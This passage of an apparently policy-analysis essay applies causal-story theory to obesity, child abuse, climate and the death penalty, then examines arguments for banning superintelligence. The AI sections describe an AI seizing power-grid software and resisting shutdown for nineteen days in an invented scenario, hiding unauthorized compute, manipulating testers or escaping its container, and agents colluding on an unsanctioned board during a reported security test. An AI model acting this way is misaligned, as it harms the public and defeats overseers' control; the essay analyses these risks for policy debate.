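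Experiments can test whether causal stories change support for policy, and on obesity they have mostly found no effect. Reynolds, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Evidence about the Causes of Obesity and Support for Obesity Policies*, gave 1,681 British adults either no message or one of four messages about how price, availability and marketing shape what people do. They then asked about a package of a 20 percent tax on confectionery, smaller unhealthy ready meals and a ban on advertising unhealthy food during children's television. None of the messages raised support, and one slightly weakened the belief that the environment causes obesity, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The team then tried to repeat, with British and American participants, two earlier American experiments that had reported gains, and found no gain in either belief or support.

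A meta-analysis published a month later, *Communicating evidence about the environment's role in obesity* (Reynolds, Vasiljevic and colleagues, 2020), pooled twelve experiments with 7,353 participants. Messages about the environment's role in obesity raised support for policy by 0.05 standard deviations compared with no message, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.10. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Leaving out the weaker studies barely changed the result.

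The messages also failed to change what people thought caused obesity. That effect was 0.03, and no easier to distinguish from zero. If the messages didn't shift blame, the experiments can't show how a shift in blame would have affected policy support, so they don't refute Stone. They do show that a paragraph of expert evidence is a poor way to shift blame when people, unlike readers of a report about an unfamiliar crash, have had years to make up their minds.

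More recent work makes it doubtful that belief about causes is the main obstacle. *A mental model of obesity* (Robertson, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,400 people in Ireland, Britain and the United States and compared their views with those of 51 experts. The public assigned 54 percent of the blame for the obesity epidemic to individuals, and the experts 21 percent. The paper suggests that public health campaigns should do more to challenge beliefs about causes, but this is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis or with the paper's own comparison of countries. When people explained the epidemic in their own words, over 70 percent of Americans named at least one cause in society or the environment, compared with 64 percent in Britain and about half in Ireland. Yet the Americans preferred the mildest policies of the three. They may have blamed the food supply and still not wanted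 government to change it.

### Child abuse, a new cause and a quick law

Barbara Nelson's *Making an Issue of Child Abuse* (1984) describes how people came to see child abuse as a harm within human control, which led to legislation unusually quickly. Cruelty to children was already known in the nineteenth century, and reformers founded the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children in the 1870s after the case of a beaten girl named Mary Ellen. Public interest then faded for decades, and doctors who treated injured infants generally accepted the parents' explanation that the child had fallen.

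X-rays undermined that account. In the 1940s and 1950s, radiologists described small children with several broken bones at different stages of healing, which a single fall cannot produce. In 1962, "The Battered-Child Syndrome", by the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and his colleagues, drew on hospital reports of 302 cases in one year. Of these children, 33 had died and 85 had suffered permanent brain damage. The article gave doctors a diagnosis that included a cause, and gave reporters a name for what they had been covering as isolated crimes.

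The Children's Bureau, a small federal agency, drew up a model law in 1963 that required doctors to report suspected abuse. By 1967 every state had a reporting law, and in 1974 Congress passed the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act. In Nelson's account, the press, the Bureau's officials and state legislators all helped to advance the issue. The politics were also easy, since a reporting law cost a state very little and no one lobbied on behalf of abusive parents. Walter Mondale, the senator behind the federal act, joked that not even President Nixon was in favour of child abuse. Nixon had vetoed Mondale's child-care bill in 1971.

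Supporters kept the causal story narrow to preserve that advantage. They described abuse as a sickness of individual parents, whom doctors and social workers could treat. When the scholar David Gil told Mondale's hearings in 1973 that poverty contributed to abuse, Mondale pressed him to agree that it also happened in comfortable homes. Blaming poverty would have required a far more expensive remedy and made many more enemies. This fits Stone's suggestion that causal stories do better when they don't call for a large transfer of wealth.

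This sequence supports Stone's argument about as well as a single case can, since new evidence and a new name came before the laws, but it can't show how much the causal story contributed. The model law was cheap and unopposed, so legislators might have passed it even with a much weaker account of the cause. The laws also achieved less than their quick passage might suggest. Reports of abuse rose far faster than funding to help the families concerned.

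### Climate change, an accepted cause and slow action

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) opens with a 2003 speech by Senator James Inhofe, who then chaired the Senate's environment committee. Inhofe called catastrophic global warming a hoax and said that "natural variability", not the burning of fossil fuels, was the overwhelming influence on the climate. In Stone's terms, he was defending an accidental cause. Jones and Baumgartner, who study how governments handle information, judged nearly all of his evidence misleading or wrong.

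Those who disputed human-caused warming have since decisively lost the scientific argument. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on warming unequivocal, and most governments and most of the public in rich countries accept it. Yet the world now emits over 60 percent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. The harm is now widely attributed to human action rather than nature, but the policy that should follow on a simple reading of Stone has come slowly and in pieces.

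Inhofe's speech contains a clue to why. He also argued that the Kyoto treaty, which set targets for cutting emissions, would do almost nothing to lower the earth's temperature, and Jones and Baumgartner conceded that he was right about that. An opponent who has lost the argument about the cause can still argue that the remedy is useless or ruinous. That argument is much easier to win for a harm like global warming. Nearly everyone who heats a house or takes a bus adds to the warming, so the human cause is complex, with no single actor in control. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and gets a small share of the benefit.

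Since 2017 a number of American cities and states have tried to narrow the blame for climate change by suing oil companies, citing documents in which the firms' own scientists forecast the warming decades ago. This is the move from inadvertent to intentional cause that Stone described. It has gone slowly, partly because the parties have spent years arguing over which courts may hear the cases. Governments have done more where they could act without blaming anyone. In 2022 the United States passed large subsidies for clean energy, though Congress cut many of them back in 2025. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024 and emits about half as much greenhouse gas as it did in 1990.

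Stone's theory can fairly be defended as an account of how harms reach the agenda, which climate change certainly has. But that makes the theory much more modest, since it then predicts that governments will argue about a harm and leaves open whether they will act. Even the modest version has a problem, because governments also act on harms that nobody caused. They vaccinate against diseases and build levees against floods, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, as practice for deflecting one headed for Earth. People need to think that somebody could prevent the harm, and a human cause is only one reason to think so.

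### How often issues are reframed

In Nelson's study and most others like it, scholars chose cases because something had changed, so they saw the successful stories and few of the failures. Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech tried to avoid this problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by drawing a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. They interviewed the people involved and followed each issue for about four years. Only four of the issues were reframed, and those only partly. Policy did not change on most of the 98.

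According to the study, this is unsurprising because the officials and lobbyists around an issue have usually worked on it for years and have heard every argument. When one side tries a new description, the other side answers it the same week. Outsiders remember the exceptions, such as the campaign to call the estate tax a "death tax", and overestimate the effect of a clever phrase.

If stories seldom change, something else must determine which harms governments attend to. John Kingdon emphasised worsening indicators, disasters that concentrate attention, and solutions whose backers have been waiting for a problem. On this view, the flood at Buffalo Creek put dam safety before Congress, and the arguments about God and the slate truck had little to do with it. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a chapter of his textbook on policy theory, adds that decision-makers have so little attention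 to give that looking at one issue means ignoring 99 others.

But people still have to interpret indicators and disasters. Pedestrian deaths in the United States have risen for years without producing much pressure on anyone, and broken bones in infants weren't treated as an indicator of a problem until there were X-rays, a journal article and a name for it. Cairney similarly writes that the significance of an event is open to interpretation and competition. An event gives an opening to people who already have a causal story, and Merry found the environmental groups using one within days of the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

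Only four of 98 issues were partially reframed over four years, but issues last much longer than that. If reframing continued at that pace and affected issues at random, about a third of all issues would go through it within forty years. This figure is only a rough guide, because the real rate surely isn't steady and the four cases were partial, but it shows how reframing can be rare in any one Congress and common over the life of an issue.

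Baumgartner himself has argued, with Bryan Jones, that these rare changes account for much of what happens in policy. In their theory, as Cairney explains it, a small circle of officials and interest groups often controls an issue by presenting it as technical or already solved. Outsiders look for a friendlier audience, such as a court or a different committee, and present the issue differently. They usually fail, but when they succeed, the circle can break up quickly, and policy that had stood still for decades changes a great deal. Baumgartner and Jones found this pattern in American policy on tobacco, pesticides, nuclear power and other issues.

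The death penalty provides the best evidence that such a change in the story can matter by itself. In *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008), Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun analysed more than forty years of newspaper coverage. In the 1990s reporters turned from the morality of executions to the people whom courts had wrongly condemned, and wrongful convictions began to look less like freak errors and more like predictable products of the system. American courts passed more than 300 death sentences a year in the mid-1990s and fewer than 150 in 2005. Murders fell in the same period, and more juries could choose life without parole, so the change in coverage can't explain the whole decline. But unlike most case histories in this field, the study measured coverage separately from sentences and allowed for the number of murders, and it still found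 that coverage had a substantial effect.

### When a new causal story has led to law

The successful stories had evidence that ruled out accident, gathered by people in their ordinary work. Radiologists had found the fractures, and Eastman had counted the dead. DNA tests gave the innocence story similar support because they could prove that the wrong man was on death row. The obesity messages also cited research but failed, though they were aimed at the general public. Kempe's article reached paediatricians and, through them, the officials who drafted the model law. Specialists may be easier to convince than voters when the evidence comes from their own field.

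Policy is also easier to make when a law can reach the cause at a few points, as a comparison of the ozone layer and the climate shows. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The science was less settled than climate science is today, but a few companies made the gases, and DuPont, the largest, expected to be able to sell substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, and the companies that sell fossil fuels have no comparable substitute to sell.

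Reformers also need to be able to outlast their opponents. In 2012 New York City limited sugary drinks to 16 ounces, on the theory that large portions cause people to drink more. As Robertson and colleagues recount, the beverage industry sued and won in 2014. Denmark introduced a tax on saturated fat in 2011 and dropped it the next year for fiscal reasons. Critics didn't have to prove in either case that overweight people had only themselves to blame. The beverage companies persuaded the courts that New York's health board had exceeded its powers.

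These conditions come from a handful of well-known successes and failures, and nobody has counted how many stories met all of them and still failed. A change in public opinion may not belong on the list. Since 2018 Britain has taxed manufacturers and importers of sugary drinks according to how much sugar the drinks contain, and many companies cut the sugar before the first payment was due. The government had acted on a story in which the maker was responsible for the harm, yet eight years later the British public still assigned more than half of the blame for obesity to individuals.

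## The argument that unsolvable alignment makes building AI a choice that can be forbidden

Eastman could count deaths and Kempe had X-rays, but people who want to ban the most powerful AI systems are asking governments to act on a harm that hasn't happened, so they focus on the decision to build these systems. They argue that if nobody can make superintelligence safe, then building it is itself the dangerous act, and a company that builds it is imposing the danger on everyone else.

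### Who makes the argument

Yampolskiy worked on AI control for almost a decade before he concluded that it was impossible. In September 2026 he told Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification, "If we build general superintelligence, we would not be able to control it."

His argument starts with the difficulty of predicting how a system might fail. Someone who writes a program to book flights can list the ways it might go wrong, such as booking a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive, and test for each. Nobody can write that list for a system that invents new physics, because they would have to know the inventions first. Without the list, nobody can verify that the system is safe. Testing is also risky, because people have to look at a system's outputs to learn anything about it, and a clever enough system can use those outputs to manipulate them or to find a flaw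 in its container.

Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *On Controllability of AI* that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, though he agreed with Yudkowsky that people should study the problem in detail before accepting such a limit. He now compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without a mistake, no matter how much it changed itself or who attacked it. No software meets that standard, but Yampolskiy thinks it is the right one because people might not get a second chance if a superintelligence made a mistake. His argument depends on this further claim, because a mistake that people can notice and correct is an ordinary fault.

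Yampolskiy would still allow narrow AI tools, and his example is a model that only predicts how proteins fold.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him, make a similar demand from a different premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die, a thesis that a reviewer quotes in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such a system needn't hate anyone, but would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would "die as a side effect".

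Steven Adler writes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could solve alignment by trial and error, as the pioneers of flight did, and would like superintelligence to be built in the coming decades. But a failed trial might leave nobody to try again, so they want governments to stop development for now. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an international treaty shutting AI down, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, the two men deny being pessimists in general and say there is hope for the future to go well.

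The anonymous *Open letter to doomers* argues that alignment is impossible, "literally and completely", because human wants change all the time and an AI would also change unpredictably as it dealt with the world, so it would stray however well it started. Although the letter says the world may be about to end, it calls AGI "a political problem" and asks everyone who fears it to persuade other people.

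Readers of the letter objected to the premise. One pointed out that people might get safety without alignment, by controlling an AI or by building only passive tools. Another asked why a power that differs from us even slightly must be intolerable, when children live under parents and citizens under governments. The author answered that a government consists of people, who would at some point refuse orders to destroy their own society, whereas an AGI would not need anyone's cooperation. This is a good answer about governments, but it does not explain why passive tools would fail.

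Other campaigners don't rely on the claim that alignment is impossible. The founder of Evitable, a new group, argues only that the risk of losing control of superhuman AI is large and not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that extinction could be more likely than not, and calls for an international ban because no other measure would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This version of the argument is the easiest to defend because an opponent would have to show that the risk is small, not just uncertain.

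### A developer that once agreed

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains the same inference, and a ban would stop Anthropic too. It describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic said its job would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent disaster, and to warn the world's institutions so that they could act together. If the problem proved nearly unsolvable, the company suggested halting AI progress while researchers worked on it.

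In 2023 Anthropic, a leading developer, accepted that if alignment were found to be unsolvable, the building of dangerous AI should be prevented. It did not say what would count as such a finding. It warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, which would make it hard to warn people in time. It also said that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Read strictly, that is close to the campaigners' own rule, though Anthropic has continued to build more capable systems.

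It is less clear whether Anthropic still holds this view. The post was still on its website in July 2026, and in June two of its senior people, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, suggested that society should be ready to slow AI development if systems began to build their own successors. But the 2023 post had also promised that the company would commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

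In December 2025, a forum user called kouteiheika quoted a passage that reads like Anthropic's own text and gives the reasoning behind such a change. It describes the company's work as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers among those building it. A forum comment is weak evidence of a company's policy, but the passage fits the February change. Anthropic has not withdrawn the claim that it would be a reason not to build AI if safety were unsolvable, but it has made its own restraint depend more on what its rivals do.

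### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the case for a ban runs as follows.

1. If anyone builds superintelligence without having solved alignment, a catastrophe will very probably follow.
2. Nobody knows how to solve alignment, and perhaps nobody ever will.
3. Superintelligence does not arise by itself. Companies have to buy chips, fill data centres with them and decide to train the system.
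4. The people who make these decisions have heard the warnings.
5. If they go ahead, they will therefore be exposing everyone else to the catastrophe knowingly.
6. Governments can forbid people to do that, and should.

The fourth step is the easiest to support. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Builders who reject the warnings have heard them too. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." The three run Mechanize, a start-up that supplies training material for AI systems.

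The second step changes what the builder is to blame for. Pittston could have built a sound dam at Buffalo Creek, so the commissioners blamed the way it had built one. If no amount of care can make a system safe, the builder can only be at fault for building it at all. American courts make a similar distinction when they decide whether an activity, such as blasting with explosives, is abnormally dangerous. They ask, among other things, whether reasonable care could remove the risk. Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were, but the activity usually remains legal. Campaigners for a ban on AI have to go further, because compensation would be no use after human extinction.

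The first step is a conditional claim about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. It doesn't include the odds that anyone will. People often lose this distinction when they repeat the argument. Hagens told his listeners that many of them would have heard Yampolskiy put the odds that AI eventually causes human extinction above 99 percent. When Hagens asked about the number, Yampolskiy replied that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". The number is therefore his estimate of the odds of extinction if someone builds one.

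Suppose superintelligence would have a 99 percent chance of causing catastrophe if built, and there is a 90 percent chance that somebody builds it. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89 percent. If a treaty cuts the chance of building it to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 10 percent, even though the system would be just as dangerous if built. A person can therefore believe both that superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal and that people will probably survive.

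Yampolskiy makes this point easier to miss by also offering a forecast. Asked for the odds that some group would build general superintelligence, he said "they're gonna get there probably next year". Later in the conversation he said, more cautiously, that AI systems might begin improving themselves around 2027 and that he didn't know how long the rest would take. Listeners who combine the forecast with the 99 percent figure will take him to be prophesying.

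Some readers also found a story of fate in Yudkowsky and Soares. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, says they believe AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. The second claim is a fair summary if it is limited to machines built with current techniques. The first can't be right, because Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to prevent such machines, and the magazine's own subheading calls their book a proposal to "effectively outlaw promising AI progress". *Book Review*, which is friendlier, restores the conditions that the book's title leaves out and would only add "probably" before "dies".

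### One catastrophe told five ways

Stone's types of causal story show what the campaigners are trying to do, and an invented disaster illustrates this more clearly than a real one could. Suppose a company trains a new AI system and lets it manage the work in its data centres. The system starts taking over electricity suppliers' software to secure power for itself. Engineers try to shut it down and fail for nineteen days. The grid goes down in several countries in January, and 40,000 people die. People then argue about the cause.

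The company's spokesman speaks first and tells an accidental story. He says the system ran amok even though it had passed every test, similar systems had worked for years, and no expert had described a failure like this one. If the public believes him, the survivors can expect blankets and generators from the government, much as they would after an earthquake.

A journalist then obtains the training records. Engineers had rewarded the system for finishing its jobs and never penalised it for how it did so. A system trained that way will protect its electricity supply, since it can't finish anything without power. The cause now looks mechanical, because the machine was doing what it was trained to do. This fits Stone's mechanical type only loosely, since the makers wanted diligence and not a blackout. Still, people begin to ask who set the rewards.

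The next speaker is a member of the company's test team. Two months before the launch, she reported that the system had taken extra computing power without permission and hidden it. Her manager meant to look into it but was too busy. In Stone's terms this is an inadvertent cause, a story of neglect. It leads to fines, compulsory reporting and better-staffed test teams, and the company can still say that it wanted a safe product.

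Finally, a court makes the company hand over its board papers. They include a memo from a year earlier with advice to the directors that no known method could keep such a capable system under control, and an estimate that the chance of mass deaths was one in ten. The directors had considered a weaker system that would have earned less, and they voted for the stronger one. None of them wanted anyone to die, but Stone counts harm as intentional when people go ahead with full knowledge of it, and prosecutors would now try to classify the disaster as intentional.

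The directors' lawyers answer with a complex story. Three rivals were training similar systems, investors would have replaced any board that stopped, and ministers had been urging the industry to hurry. Everything in that story and in the board papers may be true.

The deaths and the machine's behaviour are the same in every version. Only facts about people, all from before the first power cut, move the harm from accident towards intent. Investigators would ask whether anyone had predicted the failure, whether the prediction had reached the people in charge, whether they had a safer option, and what they gained by refusing it.

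If it were well established that alignment is unsolvable, no developer could call a failure unforeseeable. A developer also could not say it had overlooked a precaution, since none would have made the system safe. That would leave the developer with the excuse that its rivals would have built the system anyway.

Yampolskiy told Info-Tech Research Group that he saw little difference between a superintelligent agent destroying the planet by accident and doing it on purpose. He was talking about the machine's aims, and the difference surely matters little to the victims. What the makers knew still matters, because they can be stopped before anyone is harmed.

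### What the tobacco companies knew

Campaigners for a ban sometimes compare AI developers with cigarette makers. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, discussed the comparison in *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* (Future of Life Institute Podcast, 2026). Tobacco is the best-documented case of a harm that came closer to being classed as intentional because of what the industry privately knew.

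In January 1954 the main American tobacco companies took out an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to put their customers' health above every other business consideration. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote privately, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

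For most of those forty years the companies beat nearly everyone who sued them. The Surgeon General had warned the public in 1964, so the companies' lawyers could tell juries that smokers knew the risk and chose to smoke anyway. Then a former paralegal leaked Brown & Williamson's papers, and lawsuits made millions more pages public. The documents made it much harder to argue that smokers had made an informed choice, because they showed that the companies had misled them for decades. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the industry had defrauded the public.

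Unlike the cigarette makers, several AI developers have announced their fears in public. That makes it easy to show that they knew of the danger, but it leaves no secret to expose. A chief executive who says openly that his technology might kill everyone can seem candid, even responsible. He can add that the public has heard the warnings and keeps using his products, much as employers once argued that workers had accepted the dangers of the job. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to superintelligence, and people who never use AI would face the same risk. The nearest equivalent to Yeaman's memo would be an internal finding that a particular system was much more dangerous than its developer had admitted.

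The tobacco case is also a warning to campaigners, because proof of what the companies knew led to payments, limits on advertising and stronger labels, but not to a ban. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, it expressly barred the agency from prohibiting cigarettes. Tens of millions of Americans smoked, and many others made a living from tobacco. Superintelligence has no users so far, which makes it easier to forbid now than it would be after a launch.

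### Foreseen harm and intended harm

Many people move from "they knew" to "they did it on purpose" unprompted. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each a short story. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. He orders the programme to start, and it harms the environment.

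Eighty-two percent of the people who read this version said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 percent said he had helped the environment intentionally. His knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories. Knobe repeated the test with a story about a lieutenant who sends his men up a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order moved the men into the line of fire, 77 percent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, only 30 percent said he had done so intentionally.

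Later teams have repeated the experiment many times, including with thousands of people in a large international project, and have found the same gap. This is encouraging for campaigners because it suggests the public won't require proof that a company wanted a disaster, and that proof it foresaw one and didn't care may be enough.

But Knobe's chairman is an unusually easy case, because he learns that the programme will certainly do harm and says he doesn't care. In a later study, Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian described a city planner who knows that cleaning up pollution will put people out of work, feels terrible about it and goes ahead. Most readers said that he had not increased unemployment intentionally. AI executives talk much more like the planner than the chairman. They call the risk uncertain, say that they worry about it and point to the diseases that AI may cure. If the public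 believes them, many people will hesitate to call a disaster intentional, though they may still call it the executives' fault.

### Recklessness instead of intent

That hesitation leads to an objection. The argument assumes that the builders know because they have heard the warnings, but people can hear a warning without believing it. Many developers reject the premise that a catastrophe would follow, and some critics without a stake in the industry think it is unproven. Kraus (2025) states that judgment in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. American criminal law distinguishes the two states of mind. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, a person causes harm knowingly if he is practically certain that it will follow, and recklessly if he consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. On the evidence, "recklessly" describes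 the developers better than "knowingly".

The best recent evidence for the premise comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported the next month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. People also stopped them, and none of them was anywhere near the superintelligence that the argument is about.

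Some campaigners accept the weaker charge of recklessness. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to say what motivates the companies' leaders when he discussed a possible treaty in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). The argument for a ban doesn't depend on their motives. Governments forbid drunk driving although hardly any drunk drivers mean to hurt anyone, and they punish even those who get home safely. The sixth step of the argument works just as well if the fifth reads "recklessly".

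Campaigners can also question whether the developers are entitled to their doubts. The mathematician W. K. Clifford opened *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of it, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford held the man guilty even though he sincerely believed in the ship, because he had reached that belief by stifling his doubts instead of inspecting the hull. Developers would reply that they test their systems constantly and publish much of what they find. The question is then whether their tests can reveal the danger in a system more capable than the testers, which Yampolskiy's argument about prediction addresses.

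A campaign that alleges only recklessness, rather than deliberate harm, is more accurate but may persuade fewer people. In the bison experiment, stories of deliberate harm moved opinion more reliably than stories of unintended harm, though the difference was smaller than it appeared from the headline count.

Another reply does not depend on whether alignment can be solved. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever used it, so solving alignment would not remove that danger. A perfectly obedient system could design a virus for a cult, and people can strip the safeguards from a model once they have a copy. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to cause a pandemic. Nielsen's view gives campaigners a second reason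 for a ban, but it also changes the causal story. The cult now does the killing, and the developer becomes a more distant cause, like a gun manufacturer, which American law has been reluctant to blame.

### Until solved, or forever

People who call alignment unsolvable ask for bans of different lengths, and they don't always notice the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that governments could lift once somebody solves the problem. The open letter calls for a permanent ban, which only a proof that alignment is impossible would support.

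Yampolskiy has asked for both a pause and a permanent ban. In *Roman Yampolskiy*, an episode of Into the Impossible that appeared in June 2026, he told the physicist Brian Keating that he wanted a pause until someone solved control. If he was right that control was unsolvable, he added, "that moratorium becomes a permanent ban". He can ask for this without first proving that control is unsolvable, because the pause would last as long as the problem does. In September he told Hagens that "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

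The September version needs stronger evidence than he has. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* cites a 2022 paper of his for the claim that we "now know" there is no solution. But the piece's reasons are mainly that nobody can see how present systems work or predict what they will do, which are facts about current methods and knowledge. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because energy conservation has survived every test for well over a century, and no one has comparable evidence about minds that don't exist yet.

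The two kinds of ban would look the same at first, and scientists have used the temporary kind before. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments that spliced genes between species. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed on safety measures and the work resumed. The pause ended because they could agree on what a safe experiment required and check whether a laboratory met that standard.

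A pause on superintelligence would be harder to end well. Someone would have to certify that alignment was solved for a kind of system nobody had built, and companies with billions invested would press for early approval. Yampolskiy warns that a system might already be dangerous during testing. A supporter of a permanent ban can reasonably argue that no government should be trusted with that decision, but this argument is about weak institutions and would apply even if alignment were solvable.

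### Naming the act and the actor

A legislature has to forbid a specific act, not an outcome such as catastrophe, so that people can know whether they are breaking the law and inspectors can catch them. "Building superintelligence" doesn't define such an act well, because nobody can tell from the plans for a system whether it will be superintelligent. Miotti wants to ban AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. That describes the fear well, but an inspector who waited for proof that a system could overpower humans would act too late.

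Campaigners have proposed several kinds of ban. Yampolskiy would stop companies from training general systems on all the data they can find, and make them work on one problem at a time. A company would know at once whether it was complying. But the rule would stop the successors of ordinary chatbots as well as any superintelligence, since chatbots are general systems and Yampolskiy thinks a weak form of AGI already exists. Evitable's founder would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Under a proposal in a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, Britain would first prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil, then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

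These proposals use the familiar method of forbidding something measurable that is closely linked to the danger. The draft law that followed Buffalo Creek covered dams above a certain size, though a small dam can kill people and a large one can be sound. The European Union's AI Act already uses a similar threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. A ban could forbid training above a higher figure. But developers keep learning to get the same ability out of fewer calculations, so a limit that was safe one year might be too high a few years later, and officials would have to keep lowering it.

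Naming the actor is easier, at least for now, because training the most capable systems takes enormous sums and specialised chips. Yampolskiy notes that only the United States and China are doing it, and a regulator could list the companies involved on a single page.

Biologists recently gave up a line of research under similar conditions. Some had been working towards mirror bacteria, which are built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nielsen recounts that many of these scientists then published a warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the research. There were few of them, they could say exactly what they were giving up, and they had far less money at stake than the companies that would have to give up superintelligence.

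## The argument that "unsolvable" is heard as fate

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria also stopped trying to make them, so nobody could take the warning to mean that the bacteria were inevitable. Campaigners against superintelligence can't do the same, because other people are building it. They have to persuade people both that nobody can make superintelligence safe and that governments can prevent it. Their critics, some of whom share their fears, expect most people to remember only the first claim.

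### A difficulty without a remedy

Wildavsky (2018), in *Policy Analysis Is What Information Systems Are Not*, a chapter first published in 1979, wrote that a problem "cannot exist apart from a proposed solution". He couldn't explain how the tides affect the stock market, but he didn't consider that a problem unless he had some idea of how to influence the connection. He also thought that a specific organisation had to be able to carry out the solution, since otherwise nobody would have the will to act. By that standard, a speaker who says that somebody must stop AI, without naming an organisation that could do it, hasn't yet described a problem.

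Kingdon asked for less, but he also thought that an issue without a proposal had a poor chance. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on about 250 interviews with people in and around the US government, he described three largely separate processes. People come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood changes. An issue has its best chance when somebody brings a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood together, usually during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. Specialists need to have the proposal ready, because the window tends to close before they can develop one. He also noticed that attention fades after failure, because people get frustrated and refuse to spend more time on a losing cause.

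The argument is strongest when its proponents concede that a remedy exists, since a government could try to ban superintelligence. But if alignment is unsolvable, the easiest remedies for governments would not work. Governments usually respond to an unsolved technical problem by paying for research. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, nobody could cure most cancers, and Congress spent heavily because scientists thought they might learn how. If safe superintelligence is like perpetual motion, as Yampolskiy says, alignment research has no such prospect. Safety tests wouldn't help either if no superintelligence could be safe.

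That leaves a ban, which would take more from powerful companies than any other remedy. Stone thought that causal stories are less likely to succeed when the remedy takes away a lot of wealth or power. An official who accepts that research and inspection are futile, and who doubts that a ban would hold, has nothing left to propose.

The difficulty is smaller for campaigners who say only that present methods fail, because a government can then fund research into new ones while it restrains developers.

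### Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity

The other argument concerns ordinary listeners, who aren't looking for proposals. They may forget the "if" in the warning about superintelligence and conclude that everyone is going to die, which would leave them no reason to oppose building it.

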